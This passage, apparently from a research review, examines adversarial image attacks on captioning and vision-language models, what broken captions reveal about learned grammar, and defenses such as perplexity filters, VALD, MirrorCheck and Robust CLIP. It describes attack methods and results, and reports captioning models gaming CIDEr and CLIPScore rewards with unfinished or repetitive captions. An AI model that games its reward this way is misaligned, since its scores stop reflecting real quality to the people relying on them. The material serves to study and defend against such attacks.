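Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, combined an attack on the encoder with an attack on the caption's words. They trained a generator network to fool Show, Attend and Tell by producing a perturbation for each new image in a single pass. The first of their three training losses lowers the cosine similarity between the original and altered features. The second lowers the match between the altered image and its correct caption, as measured by two additional networks. The third, the language diversity loss, is meant to make the new caption as different as possible from the correct one.

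The third loss raises the cross-entropy of the correct caption, so it is the ordinary untargeted loss. Despite its name, it does not measure how varied the language is. The researchers trained the generator with each loss separately and tested it on Flickr30k with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Loss | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47.2 | 0.228 | 0.456 |
| Image features only | 35.0 | 0.169 | 0.422 |
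| Mismatch with the caption only | 27.3 | 0.172 | 0.424 |
| Language diversity only | 26.8 | 0.171 | 0.412 |
| All three | 22.4 | 0.167 | 0.396 |

The language diversity loss lowered CIDEr much more than the feature loss did, so it replaced more of the informative words. But BLEU-4, which depends on four-word sequences, was almost identical under the two losses. If the language diversity loss had scrambled the captions, BLEU-4 should have fallen further. This is only indirect evidence, because false content also lowers BLEU-4.

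Wu and colleagues also asked people about grammar, which few studies of attacked captions do. They picked six captions at random from attacks with the full generator, and 40 people judged whether each was grammatically correct and clearly expressed. Of the 240 judgments, 220 were favorable. Most of the 20 objections concerned "a group of birds are sitting on a bed", which is grammatical but which some people found illogical.

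An untargeted attack on Show, Attend and Tell can evidently leave captions readable, although Xu and colleagues printed two ungrammatical captions from the same model. The two findings are compatible because the generator's attack was fairly mild, only about halving the CIDEr score, and six captions are a small sample. Even if all six count as grammatical, a 95% confidence interval for the share of grammatical captions would start at about 54%. The raters also judged no captions from unattacked images or from the language diversity loss alone, so that loss's separate effect on fluency is unknown.

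### How much each word depends on the image

Whether corrupted features spoil a word should depend partly on how much the decoder relies on the image for that word. One can measure this directly by keeping the text fixed, removing the image, and comparing the next-token probabilities with and without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change. The numbers below are invented for the frisbee caption.

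| Text so far | With the image | Without the image | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man throwing a | frisbee 0.80, ball 0.08, others 0.12 | frisbee 0.15, ball 0.60, others 0.25 | 1.09 |
| A man throwing a frisbee in | a 0.70, the 0.20, others 0.10 | a 0.60, the 0.30, others 0.10 | 0.03 |

In this example, the object depends on the image about 40 times as much as the article does.

*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* used a test of this type and found that words for shapes and positions depend most on the image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered geometry questions about pictures. The researchers then ran the same questions and answers through the model without the pictures and measured how much its internal state changed at each token. They identified the visual words by the average cosine similarity between a token's internal state and those of the image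 tokens.

The scores differed between right and wrong answers only for the tokens most closely tied to the image, and hardly differed for the least visual tokens. A small group of words therefore seems to carry most of the visual information, while the model writes the rest largely from text. However, a change in the model's internal state does not always change the chosen word, and a geometry answer contains far more connecting text than a caption.

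*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* builds on the observation that later tokens in long answers rely increasingly on the preceding text and less on the image. Its training method blocks the model's access to the image at selected points, computes the divergence over the next several tokens, and rewards the model when the image still matters there. The masking also hides some of the model's earlier words, so the divergence does not completely isolate the image's effect.

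Attention is a rougher measure of how much the output depends on the image. *VEAttack* reports that the tokens LLaVA-1.5 generated had an average attention score to the image of 0.10 in captioning and 0.08 in question answering. Their scores to the instruction were 0.35 and 0.47. This fits the finding that the attack damaged captions more than answers. But attention weights show only where the model takes information from, and a word can receive attention without affecting the choice of the next one.

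The effect of corrupted features also depends on the design of a recurrent captioning model. Show, Attend and Tell feeds image features to its decoder at every step, so corrupted features can affect an article such as "the" as directly as they affect a noun, even if, as Zhang and colleagues noted, a decoder normally relies more on the previous word for function words.

All these measurements are limited as evidence about attacks, because they show what happens when visual information is missing, whereas an attack supplies visual information that is wrong and sometimes extreme. LLaVA's answers about France and artificial intelligence show how large the difference can be. An article such as "the" that barely depends on the image under normal conditions may still change when the features are far outside their usual range.

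### Does a stronger language prior protect the grammar?

A pretrained language model has learned from far more text than a recurrent decoder trained only on captions, so we might expect it to have a stronger prior and to keep writing good English when the features are corrupted.

A simplified model makes the idea more exact. Suppose that the lead of a grammatical word over an ungrammatical one, measured as the difference between their logits, is the sum of a part from the text and a part from the image:

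lead = lead from the text + lead from the image

Suppose the text gives the grammatical word a lead of 5 (odds of about 150 to 1) in a decoder with a weak prior and 9 (about 8,000 to 1) in one with a strong prior. If corrupted features contribute −7, the weak decoder's lead becomes −2 and it writes the ungrammatical word, while the strong decoder still has a lead of 2. If the features contribute −12, both write the ungrammatical word. Real decoders mix text and image in more complicated ways, but the hypothesis implies that a stronger prior should keep a sentence grammatical under more disturbance, though not an unlimited amount.

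A large language model may have a second advantage. It has learned many more kinds of fluent text, so strange features can lead it to a wider range of acceptable sentences. After VT-Attack, MiniGPT-4 captioned a picture of a white box "2003 Toyota Matrix in 3D red", which reads like the title of a web page. A decoder trained only on descriptions of everyday photographs would be very unlikely to produce such a caption.

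Some of the evidence supports the hypothesis. Most of the printed captions from MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl-2 and BLIP-2 are fluent but completely false. Gao and colleagues also concluded that models with more advanced language models produced better text when an attack prevented them from stopping.

Other evidence fits less well. Of the three models in the VT-Attack comparison, LLaVA had the largest language model and was the only one to produce strings of articles. BLIP-2's confidence fell much less, although its language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as LLaVA's. Show, Attend and Tell, whose only training text was captions, produced mostly acceptable sentences under the generator's attack. A strong prior is evidently not sufficient for fluent captions, and it may not be necessary under mild attacks.

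Aafaq and colleagues compared two decoders with memories of 512 and 2,048 numbers. Their attack cut the CIDEr score from 77.0 to 10.1 on the smaller decoder and from 67.9 to 8.6 on the larger. These results are weak evidence about the prior, since both decoders learned from the same captions and the researchers did not measure grammar. They suggest that a larger decoder is no more accurate under attack when it is trained on the same text.

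### What would make the comparison fair

Old and new models differ in much more than the strength of their language priors, and the attacks on them also differ. The attack's loss alone can decide the outcome. On the same photographs, one attack broke none of LLaVA's captions, while another broke a third of them. Budgets range from 1/255 to more than 16/255, and some attacks use a penalty instead of a fixed limit. Training text affects how well a decoder learns grammar and which styles it can revert to. The encoder and the connector determine how much of the disturbance reaches the decoder.

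The decoding methods also differed. VT-Attack used greedy decoding, which is prone to loops, while Wu and colleagues used beam search with two candidates. When they varied the number of candidates from one to four, the CIDEr score of attacked captions on COCO changed only from 52.2 to 56.4. Accuracy therefore depended little on the number of candidates, but the result does not show whether fluency did.

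Among these studies, *Break the Visual Perception* comes closest to a controlled test. LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo all use the same CLIP encoder with different language models or connectors. The researchers computed each perturbation on the encoder and gave the altered image to all four models, keeping the loss, perturbation budget, photographs and decoding method the same. The paper's attack, VT-Attack, lowered the match between image and caption on every model, but the researchers scored the captions only for accuracy, not fluency. The same altered image also led different models to quite different captions, which suggests that the corrupted features had little definite content and that each decoder supplied its own.

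A direct test of the hypothesis would change only the prior. Researchers could attach two decoders of the same design to one encoder through the same type of connector, starting one from random parameters and the other from a pretrained language model, and train both on the same captions. An encoder attack does not depend on the decoder, so both could receive the same altered images at a series of increasing budgets. People would then rate the fluency of the resulting captions, and of captions for unaltered photographs, without seeing the images. If the hypothesis is right, the pretrained decoder's captions should stay grammatical at larger budgets than the other decoder's, even when they are no more accurate.

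## What broken captions show about the grammar a model has learned

Xu and colleagues concluded from two ungrammatical captions that the leading captioning models of 2019 "have not learned or understood the grammar of natural language very well". They suggested using attacks to find out which parts of grammar a model has learned.

Xu and colleagues' argument depends on two premises. The first is that untargeted attacks generally make captions ungrammatical. Two examples cannot establish this, and later attacks often left captions fluent. The second, which they did not state, is that a model that had learned grammar well would write grammatical captions for any image.

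Suppose a model writes grammatical captions for 999 of 1,000 unaltered photographs, and an attacker then finds a perturbation for each photograph that makes the model write nonsense. The attack doesn't change the model, which still writes grammatical captions for the same 999 unaltered photographs. The nonsense proves only that the model isn't guaranteed to write grammatically for every input, which was already clear because the softmax function gives every word a nonzero probability.

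*Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) tested whether text-only language models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version of it. The models did better when similar grammatical text came before the sentence. After long ungrammatical text, they did far worse than chance, usually preferring the ungrammatical version. The same parameters produced both results, so a model can fail in a strange context and still have learned the rule.

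When a model captions an attacked photograph badly, we learn little about its decoder's grammar, because the features that the decoder receives may be unlike those of any real photograph. The failure is still a fair criticism of the model as a whole, since the photograph looks ordinary to a person.

A more defensible conclusion is that grammar and vision are less separate in these models than in people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which people and vision-language models rated how acceptable sentences were. Some sentences were well formed, and others contained flaws from machine translation. Each came with a relevant image, an irrelevant image or no image. The images had almost no effect on people's ratings, but they moved a model's ratings toward the middle of the scale, so that bad sentences scored higher and good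 ones lower. Jang and colleagues suggest that people filter out the image, whereas it always enters the model's calculation.

Even so, the models' ratings agreed closely with people's. Without an image, the rank correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for InternVL3-8B and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B. A model's judgment of a sentence can therefore depend on the image even if the model has learned a lot about which sentences are acceptable.

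### Passive sentences and relative clauses

Xu and colleagues also ran a small test of whether the models could produce other styles of sentence. Most of their target captions were active sentences, because most training captions are. For this test, they chose targets in the passive voice and targets with attributive clauses, such as "who is riding a horse" in "a man who is riding a horse". They used their expectation-maximization attack on three models trained on COCO captions. One of these, SCST, was also trained with reinforcement learning, using the method it is named after, self-critical sequence training. The table also gives the attack's success rates for ordinary whole captions.

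| Model | Ordinary captions | Passive target | Attributive clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 44.0% | Failed, stayed active | Failed |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 99.3% | Succeeded | Failed |
| SCST | 99.2% | Failed, stayed active | Failed |

Xu and colleagues concluded that captioning models are less flexible than people. They gave only one example of each style and no success rates for either, so the table's last two columns are based on very little evidence.

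Chen and colleagues, who developed Show-and-Fool, had avoided such targets. They wrote that a model cannot generate a passive sentence if its training never included one. "Cannot" is too strong, since every passive sentence keeps some probability. The question is whether any image would make the model choose one as its caption. The success on Show, Attend and Tell is consistent with their remark, because the training captions were mostly but not entirely active. But the training text cannot be the whole explanation, since the SCST model learned from the same captions and still failed.

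### What a failed target can mean

An attack can fail to produce a target caption because the model has not learned the sentence structure, or because the optimizer did not find an image that would produce it. The results for ordinary captions help distinguish these causes. On Show and Tell, the attack failed for more than half of the ordinary targets, although the model had written every one of them for another photograph. The attack's failure to produce a passive sentence from this model is therefore almost no evidence that the model has not learned the structure. The same failure on the SCST model is stronger evidence, because the attack nearly always worked on that model with ordinary targets.

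Still, it is harder to find an image that produces an unusual sentence. The sentence's words start with lower probabilities, so the attack has to shift the scores further, and a sentence with an attributive clause is often longer too. The attack also penalizes large perturbations, so it may miss an image that produces the passive sentence but differs too much from the starting photograph.

The exact-string attacks that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 suggest caution in inferring what grammar a model has learned from whether an attack succeeds. Their attack on LLaVA worked only after they changed the optimization method, so an attack can fail because of the search alone. They also forced models to write random strings, which does not show that the models had learned a grammar of such strings. Similarly, the passive caption from Show, Attend and Tell does not prove that the model had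 learned the passive.

A more careful test would pair each unusual target with an ordinary one of the same length, such as "A frisbee is being thrown by a man" and "A man is throwing a red frisbee outside", which both have eight words. Researchers could then give the attack more steps and a larger perturbation budget, or let it adjust the image features directly instead of the pixels. If the active target succeeded and the passive one failed even with freely adjustable features, the decoder would be the more likely cause of the failure.

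### Narrow captions for ordinary photographs

The fluency of a model's ordinary captions is not strong evidence that it has learned grammar, because early models copied many of their captions from the training set. A model can copy a grammatical sentence without having learned the rules behind it.

Besides copying captions from their training data, these models can compose reasonable new ones. When Vinyals and colleagues looked at the 15 most probable captions for each image instead of only the best one, about half were new sentences, and these had similar BLEU scores.

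The models' vocabulary is also narrow. *Phrase-based Image Captioning with Hierarchical LSTM Model* (2017) treated the words that appeared in both the training data and the human captions of the test images as those a good model could have used. Two captioning models used only about 10% of them. *CaptionSmiths* (2025) still found limited vocabulary in the models it used for comparison.

Devlin and colleagues tested how well captioning systems handle new combinations of familiar things. They sorted the test images by visual similarity to the training images. On the most familiar fifth, their recurrent model beat a system that first picks words that fit the image and then arranges them into a caption, with a BLEU score of about 32.0 against 29.9. On the least familiar fifth, the recurrent model scored lower, at 18.8 against 20.9. It seems to have depended more on having seen similar scenes.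 BLEU scores don't show whether its captions for unfamiliar scenes were false or malformed.

A narrow range of captions can hide both gaps in a model's grammar and grammar it has learned. Suppose an active caption has a probability of 5% and its passive version 1% for every photograph. A decoder that always picks the most probable caption would never write a passive sentence, even if the model gave every well-formed passive a far higher probability than its ungrammatical versions.

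### Training that breaks captions without an attack

Some captioning models write ungrammatical captions for unaltered photographs because of how researchers trained them. After a model learns from human captions, researchers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes captions, a scoring method rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. This can raise the score but make the grammar worse.

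Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, found unfinished captions in the output of models trained with reinforcement learning to raise their CIDEr scores. On COCO photographs, 46.4% of one model's captions ended with phrases such as "with a" or "on a", compared with none before this training. One caption read "a tall building with a clock tower with a". The extra words raise CIDEr because they match sequences common in human captions.

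Guo and colleagues tried two repairs. The first allowed a word only if the sequence it formed with the previous two or three words occurred at least five times in the training captions. This reduced the choice at each step from more than 9,000 words to an average of 56. The second excluded words to which a separate language model, trained on the same captions, assigned too low a probability. The table shows the results for a model with visual attention.

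| Training | CIDEr | Unfinished captions |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 95.1 | 0.0% |
| CIDEr reward | 105.7 | 43.7% |
| CIDEr reward, bad endings removed afterward | 100.8 | 0.0% |
| CIDEr reward, only known four-word sequences | 102.0 | 0.0% |
| CIDEr reward, language-model filter | 105.9 | 0.0% |

With the language-model filter, the captions scored as high as before and none were unfinished. In a comparison on 200 images, people preferred the captions from the four-word method 400 times and those from the unrestricted reward 251 times, with 349 ties.

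An even simpler repair is to count the end token as a word when calculating CIDEr. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) reports that the same fragments appeared when the token was left out and disappeared once it was included. Human captions do not end with "with a", so an end token after those words matches nothing and the incomplete caption gets a lower score. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports similar endings, such as "a woman is talking to a", which the same repair largely prevented.

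In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a model to raise the CLIPScore of its captions. CLIPScore is not very sensitive to word order, and the captions became detailed but ungrammatical. One description of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

To repair this, the researchers added a small network to CLIP's text encoder. They trained it to distinguish human captions from copies that they had damaged by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. Its output g is the estimated probability that a caption is grammatical, and the new reward was

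reward = 2 × CLIPScore + g

For the same photograph, the model now wrote "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". The average CIDEr score rose from 11.2 to 71.0, while CLIPScore fell from 0.86 to 0.79. Cho and colleagues did not count how many captions were grammatical.

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, did count them, with an automatic classifier. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a method of their own, called DiCO, which keeps the model close to its original version. DiCO derives from the objective

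maximize (average reward) − β × D(new model, original model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' caption probabilities, and β sets how strongly the method discourages changes. The table shows the share of captions that the classifier labeled grammatical. PAC-Score is a variant of CLIPScore trained further on cleaner captions.

| Image encoder | CLIPScore reward | PAC-Score reward | CLIPScore reward with DiCO |
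|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 71.6% | 96.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.9% | 73.3% | 94.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.6% | 72.6% | 95.4% |

Many of the errors were repetitions, as in "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors in a garden". *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that trains the scoring model to reject such captions. With ResNet-50 features, captions contained an average of 1.5 repeated words before reinforcement learning, 11.8 after training on CLIPScore and 2.7 after training on the new reward.

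These results are better evidence than attacked captions of a model's grammar on ordinary images, because nobody altered the photographs. They show that a captioning model can lose fluency even on unaltered images. But models of the same design write grammatical captions when trained with a different objective, so the errors do not show a general inability to learn grammar.

The loss in an untargeted attack has no term for grammar, and neither do the CIDEr and CLIPScore rewards. Whether the optimization changes the image, as in an attack, or the model, as in reinforcement learning, an ungrammatical caption may only mean that it reached a high score at a point where the text happened to be bad.

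### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair tests grammar more directly. It consists of two sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, the test can cover structures that never appear in its captions.

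The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), it has 1,000 English pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Random guessing scores 50%. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers, found that language models generally do well, especially large ones and those trained on a lot of text. It also warns that the average score weights easy and hard phenomena equally and leaves out rules that are difficult to express as pairs.

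Probability is an imperfect measure of grammaticality. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-2 gave an ungrammatical sentence 146 trillion times the probability of a grammatical one. The ungrammatical sentence contained a common mistake, while the grammatical one had a complicated and unusual meaning. A good minimal pair reduces this problem because both sentences are about the same thing. The paper also reports that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, was a better guide to grammaticality than the probabilities were.

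Models that learn from images and captions have often done worse on grammar tests such as BLiMP than models that learn from text alone. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 100 million words. For the multimodal models, 50 million of those words were ordinary text and 50 million were captions, with one list of image features per picture. The standard model averaged 75.2% on BLiMP when trained on text alone and 71.4% when trained with captions and images as well.

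To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on the captions without the images, using a second design that runs the same layers four times.

| Training of the repeated-layer model | BLiMP score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 76.2% |
| Half text, half captions, no images | 70.5% |
| Half text, half captions, with images | 72.3% |

Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the change in language data. Adding the images raised the score by 1.85 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.67 to 5.37, so the images may have had no effect. We cannot attribute the whole decline to the captions, because the remaining text and the presentation of the data also changed. Transcripts of speech to and by children made up 57% of the remaining text instead of 28%.

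*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) describes a related explanation from earlier work, that a text model loses some of its grammar when it is trained further on captions with poor language. In *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025) recovered part of the lost ability by taking a weighted average of the parameters of a multimodal model and a text-only model.

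These results somewhat support a modest version of the 2019 conclusion, since captions appear to be a poor source of grammar. A decoder trained only on captions, such as Show and Tell's, may well have gaps in its grammar. But the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and the scores do not apply to vision-language models built on large language models.

BLiMP has no images, and it does not test whether a model understands what a structure means. *The BLA Benchmark* (Chen, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2023) tests this for passives, relative clauses and phrases joined by "and". It pairs each photograph with two true and two false sentences, all intended to be grammatical. For a picture of a woman feeding a man, "the man is fed by the woman" is true and "the woman is fed by the man" is false. Human accuracy exceeded 85% on each structure, but the five multimodal models tested,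 including BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, generally did poorly. A model might therefore score a correct passive above a broken one and still misidentify who is feeding whom.

### Scoring a pair on clean and attacked images

Researchers could combine minimal pairs with attacks. For a grammatical sentence S⁺, its ungrammatical twin S⁻ and an image I, the model's preference is

M(I) = ln P(S⁺ | I) − ln P(S⁻ | I)

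Both probabilities come from teacher forcing, and the model passes if M is positive. The table shows the calculation for "A man is throwing a frisbee" and "A man are throwing a frisbee", using invented probabilities for a clean photograph and an attacked copy. It leaves out the end token, which would have nearly the same probability after both sentences.

| Word | Clean, "is" | Clean, "are" | Attacked, "is" | Attacked, "are" |
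|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| man | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| is / are | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| throwing | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| frisbee | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the clean photograph, the grammatical sentence is 1,200 times as probable as its twin, so M is about 7.1. On the attacked copy, it is 20 times as probable, and M is about 3.0. The attack has made the true caption about 76,000 times less probable, but it has only weakened the model's preference for the correct verb.

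The attack should not suppress S⁺ itself, because that would directly lower the probability of "is" after "A man", and the test would partly measure the attack's own objective. Researchers could instead suppress a different caption of the photograph, or attack only the encoder. They should also score each pair with random noise of the same size as the attack, to separate the attack's effect from that of any disturbance, and with no image, to measure the language prior. With 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error for the pass rate would be about three percentage points.

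| Clean images | Attacked images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The model has not learned the rule |
| Passes | Fails | The model has learned the rule, but the corrupted features override it |
| Passes | Passes | The model follows the rule on both, at least for this kind of error |

A model could pass the test on the attacked image and still write an ungrammatical caption for it. In the worked example, "is" has a probability of 0.04 after "A man". If "the" were the most likely word there, with a probability of 0.30, greedy decoding would write "A man the", even though the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Some of the pairs should therefore come from errors the model makes under attack.

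One such error is "A man is a in a street with a bus", which Show, Attend and Tell wrote when an attack fixed some of its words. The corrected version, "A man is in a street with a bus", is one word shorter, and shorter sentences tend to have higher probabilities. Lappin describes a score called SLOR that corrects for this:

SLOR = (ln P(S) − ln Pᵤ(S)) / |S|

Pᵤ(S) is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's individual words, and |S| is the sentence's length. Subtracting log Pᵤ(S) keeps rare words from lowering the score, and dividing by |S| makes sentences of different lengths comparable. For captions, P(S) would become P(S | I), and the researchers would compare the SLOR values for the clean and attacked images.

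## Whether bad grammar gives an attack away

A blind reader can't check a caption against the photograph, and usually has only the caption and the text around it to go on. If an attack produces "A man is a in a street with a bus", the reader may notice from the odd wording that something is wrong. "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed" offers no such clue, even if the photograph shows a stop sign.

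### How blind readers treat wrong captions

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) observed six blind people reading 14 tweets with automatic captions. Six of the captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that an algorithm had written the captions and that some would be wrong.

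The participants mostly believed the captions anyway. When a caption did not fit its tweet, they tended to invent an explanation. In one tweet, someone asked why Italy isn't kinder to gay people, above a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's David. The picture was captioned "a person holding a tennis racquet and she seems neutral face", and one participant decided that it showed a tennis player who might be gay. Another participant said she trusted the captions only about half the time, but that she would probably have shared a photo of Hillary Clinton, thinking it showed a skateboarder, because it was captioned "a man is doing a trick on a skateboard at night".

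Both captions were ungrammatical and began with a statement of low confidence, yet these readers were not suspicious enough. However, the study did not test the effect of grammar, and the errors were mild. A reader who overlooks "she seems neutral face" might still notice "spider web" repeated eight times in a row.

In a follow-up experiment, 100 blind or visually impaired people rated captions for ten tweets. The researchers randomly varied whether each caption came with its chance of being right or its chance of being wrong. For captions that did not fit the tweet, stressing the chance of error slightly lowered average trust, from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, and average helpfulness, from 3.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The analysis seems to have treated about 400 ratings as independent, although each person gave four of them, so it probably overstates the certainty of the results.

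Warnings also depend on the captioning system assigning low confidence to wrong captions. In the experiment, one system was 98% confident that a photo of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse. A targeted attacker can choose a caption that suits the surrounding text, leaving the reader no mismatch to notice. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) says that very little is known about how blind people make sense of AI outputs.

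### A filter for badly written captions

A simple software filter could look for bad grammar by computing each caption's perplexity under a separate language model and rejecting captions above a threshold. The table applies a threshold of 100 to captions from earlier examples, using invented perplexities.

| Caption | Origin | Perplexity | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed" | Targeted, whole caption | 15 | Accepts |
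| "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee" | Targeted, keywords | 20 | Accepts |
| "A man is a in a street with a bus" | Targeted, fixed positions | 150 | Rejects |
| "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." | Untargeted, 1/255 | 30 | Accepts |
| "Armadillo is riding armadillo." | Untargeted, 4/255 | 400 | Rejects |
| "spider web", eight times | Untargeted, 4/255 | 3 | Accepts |
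| "Banana for drink." | No attack | 600 | Rejects |

The filter rejects the armadillo caption partly because the scene is strange, and it accepts the looping caption because repetition is easy to predict. A separate rule against using the same pair of words three times would catch the loop.

The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of false alarms among the captions a filter rejects. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are attacked and that the filter rejects 5% of the captions of clean images. Of the attacked images' captions, 80 are fluent, 15 are ungrammatical and five repeat in a loop. If the filter rejects the fluent false captions at the same 5% rate, it catches four of them. If it also catches 14 of the ungrammatical captions and none of the loops, it stops 18 attacks and misses 82. It also rejects 495 captions of clean images, so about 96% of its rejections are false alarms. Even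 if all 100 attacks produced ungrammatical captions and the filter caught 93 of them, 84% of its rejections would be false alarms.

*A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning* (Shalev, Shalev and Keshet, 2022) is the nearest known test of such a filter, though it used unusual images instead of attacks. The researchers tested six captioning models on eight sets of these images, including unfamiliar objects, random noise and corrupted photographs. They used the probability that a model gave its own caption, instead of a separate language model's perplexity. A low probability was an effective sign of an unusual image, and the models' uncertainty was mostly in nouns, verbs and adjectives. The researchers described the example captions as natural but only loosely related to the images, so a grammar check would probably have accepted them.

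This result may not carry over to attacks. A targeted attack raises the model's probability for the target caption, which would make the caption more likely to pass this filter. Some untargeted attacks might be easier to detect. VT-Attack, for example, greatly reduced LLaVA's confidence in the words it generated, though it affected BLIP-2 far less.

### Checking the caption against the image

Other defenses check the caption's content, so they can also catch fluent false captions. The defense in *VALD* relies on the fact that cropping or blurring an image often disrupts an adversarial perturbation but leaves the scene recognizable. It has four steps:

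1. It makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression. If the encoder's features for the copies are close enough to those for the original, the model captions the original as usual.
2. Otherwise, the model captions the original and all ten copies.
3. A sentence encoder compares the meanings of the 11 captions. If they agree closely, the original caption stands.
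4. If they disagree, a language model combines the details that most of the captions share into a new caption, without using the image.

The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL on 1,000 COCO images with three attacks. MF-ii and MixAttack use the encoder's parameters, while M-Attack is a black-box method. The defense detected between 91.2% and 99.9% of the attacked images, depending on the model and the attack. In most of the cases it missed, the attack had barely changed the caption.

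The defense wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean images, about as many as the perplexity filter in the example. But these false alarms do less harm, because the reader still gets a caption. On clean images, LLaVA's captions were about as similar in meaning to human captions with the defense as without it (0.723 and 0.722). A clean image that passes the first step takes about 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 without the defense. Running all four steps takes 22.9 seconds.

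The defense can fail when the altered copies all lead to the same mistake. For a noisy picture of two motorcycles, the captions for most of the copies mentioned a third motorcycle, and so did the final caption. Attackers can also prepare for the alterations. M-Attack includes cropping in its calculations, and a version of the defense that used only crops did nothing against it. The full mix of alterations worked much better, but none of the three attacks was designed to defeat that mix. Malik and colleagues found random alterations effective too, but they also assumed an attacker who knows the model's parameters and not the alterations.

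*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-to-image model to generate a picture from the caption, then compares that picture with the original image using one or more image encoders. If the similarity of their features falls below a threshold, the method flags the image. For example, if a photo of a stop sign were captioned as a teddy bear, the generated picture would look nothing like the photo.

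Comparing the caption directly with the image would be simpler, but Fares and colleagues argue that models such as CLIP are too insensitive to word order and the relations between objects. In their tests, a direct CLIP comparison correctly classified only 51–62% of images as clean or attacked, compared with 50% for guessing.

The table shows the accuracy of a version of MirrorCheck that chooses its drawing model and encoders at random. Half of the test images were clean. JailGuard is an earlier method that compares the responses a model gives to altered copies of an input, and the third step of *VALD* makes the same comparison. AttackVLM is a targeted attack. One version transfers perturbations from another model, and the other queries the target model. Attack-Bard is an untargeted attack on image features.

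| Model | Attack | MirrorCheck | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | AttackVLM, transfer | 93% | 79% |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, query | 99% | 80% |
| BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | 95% | 89% |
| LLaVA | Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack | 85% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo | Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack | 81% | 87% |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, transfer | 67% | 85% |

MirrorCheck worked best on BLIP and BLIP-2, but comparing responses to altered images worked better on OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4. The researchers list BLIP-2, OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4 under question answering, and a short answer may give the text-to-image model less information than a caption.

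A simpler version of MirrorCheck, with a fixed set of encoders, wrongly flagged about 10% of clean images for BLIP and 13% for UniDiffuser, another captioning model. Its threshold is chosen to best separate clean images from attacked ones, so setting it requires examples of attacks, while *VALD* sets its threshold using only clean images.

Fares and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defense and tried to make the drawing resemble the altered image. With seven or more randomly chosen encoders, detection accuracy stayed above 98%, but this test used only ten pairs of images and targets. In another test, where the attacker knew every encoder in use, accuracy ranged from 50% to 85%. The researchers call this high, although 50% is no better than guessing.

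Neither defense depends on bad grammar. If the caption for a picture of giraffes repeats "spider web", the drawing will probably show a web, and the mismatch will be obvious. Small errors are harder to catch, since replacing "frisbee" with "ball" might hardly change the drawing.

### Encoders that resist perturbations

A defense can also try to prevent the false caption in the first place. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's image encoder with a method called FARE. For each training image, they searched for the perturbation that moved the features furthest from those the original encoder gives the clean image. They then adjusted the new encoder to bring the features back:

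minimize max ‖φ(I + δ) − φ_original(I)‖²

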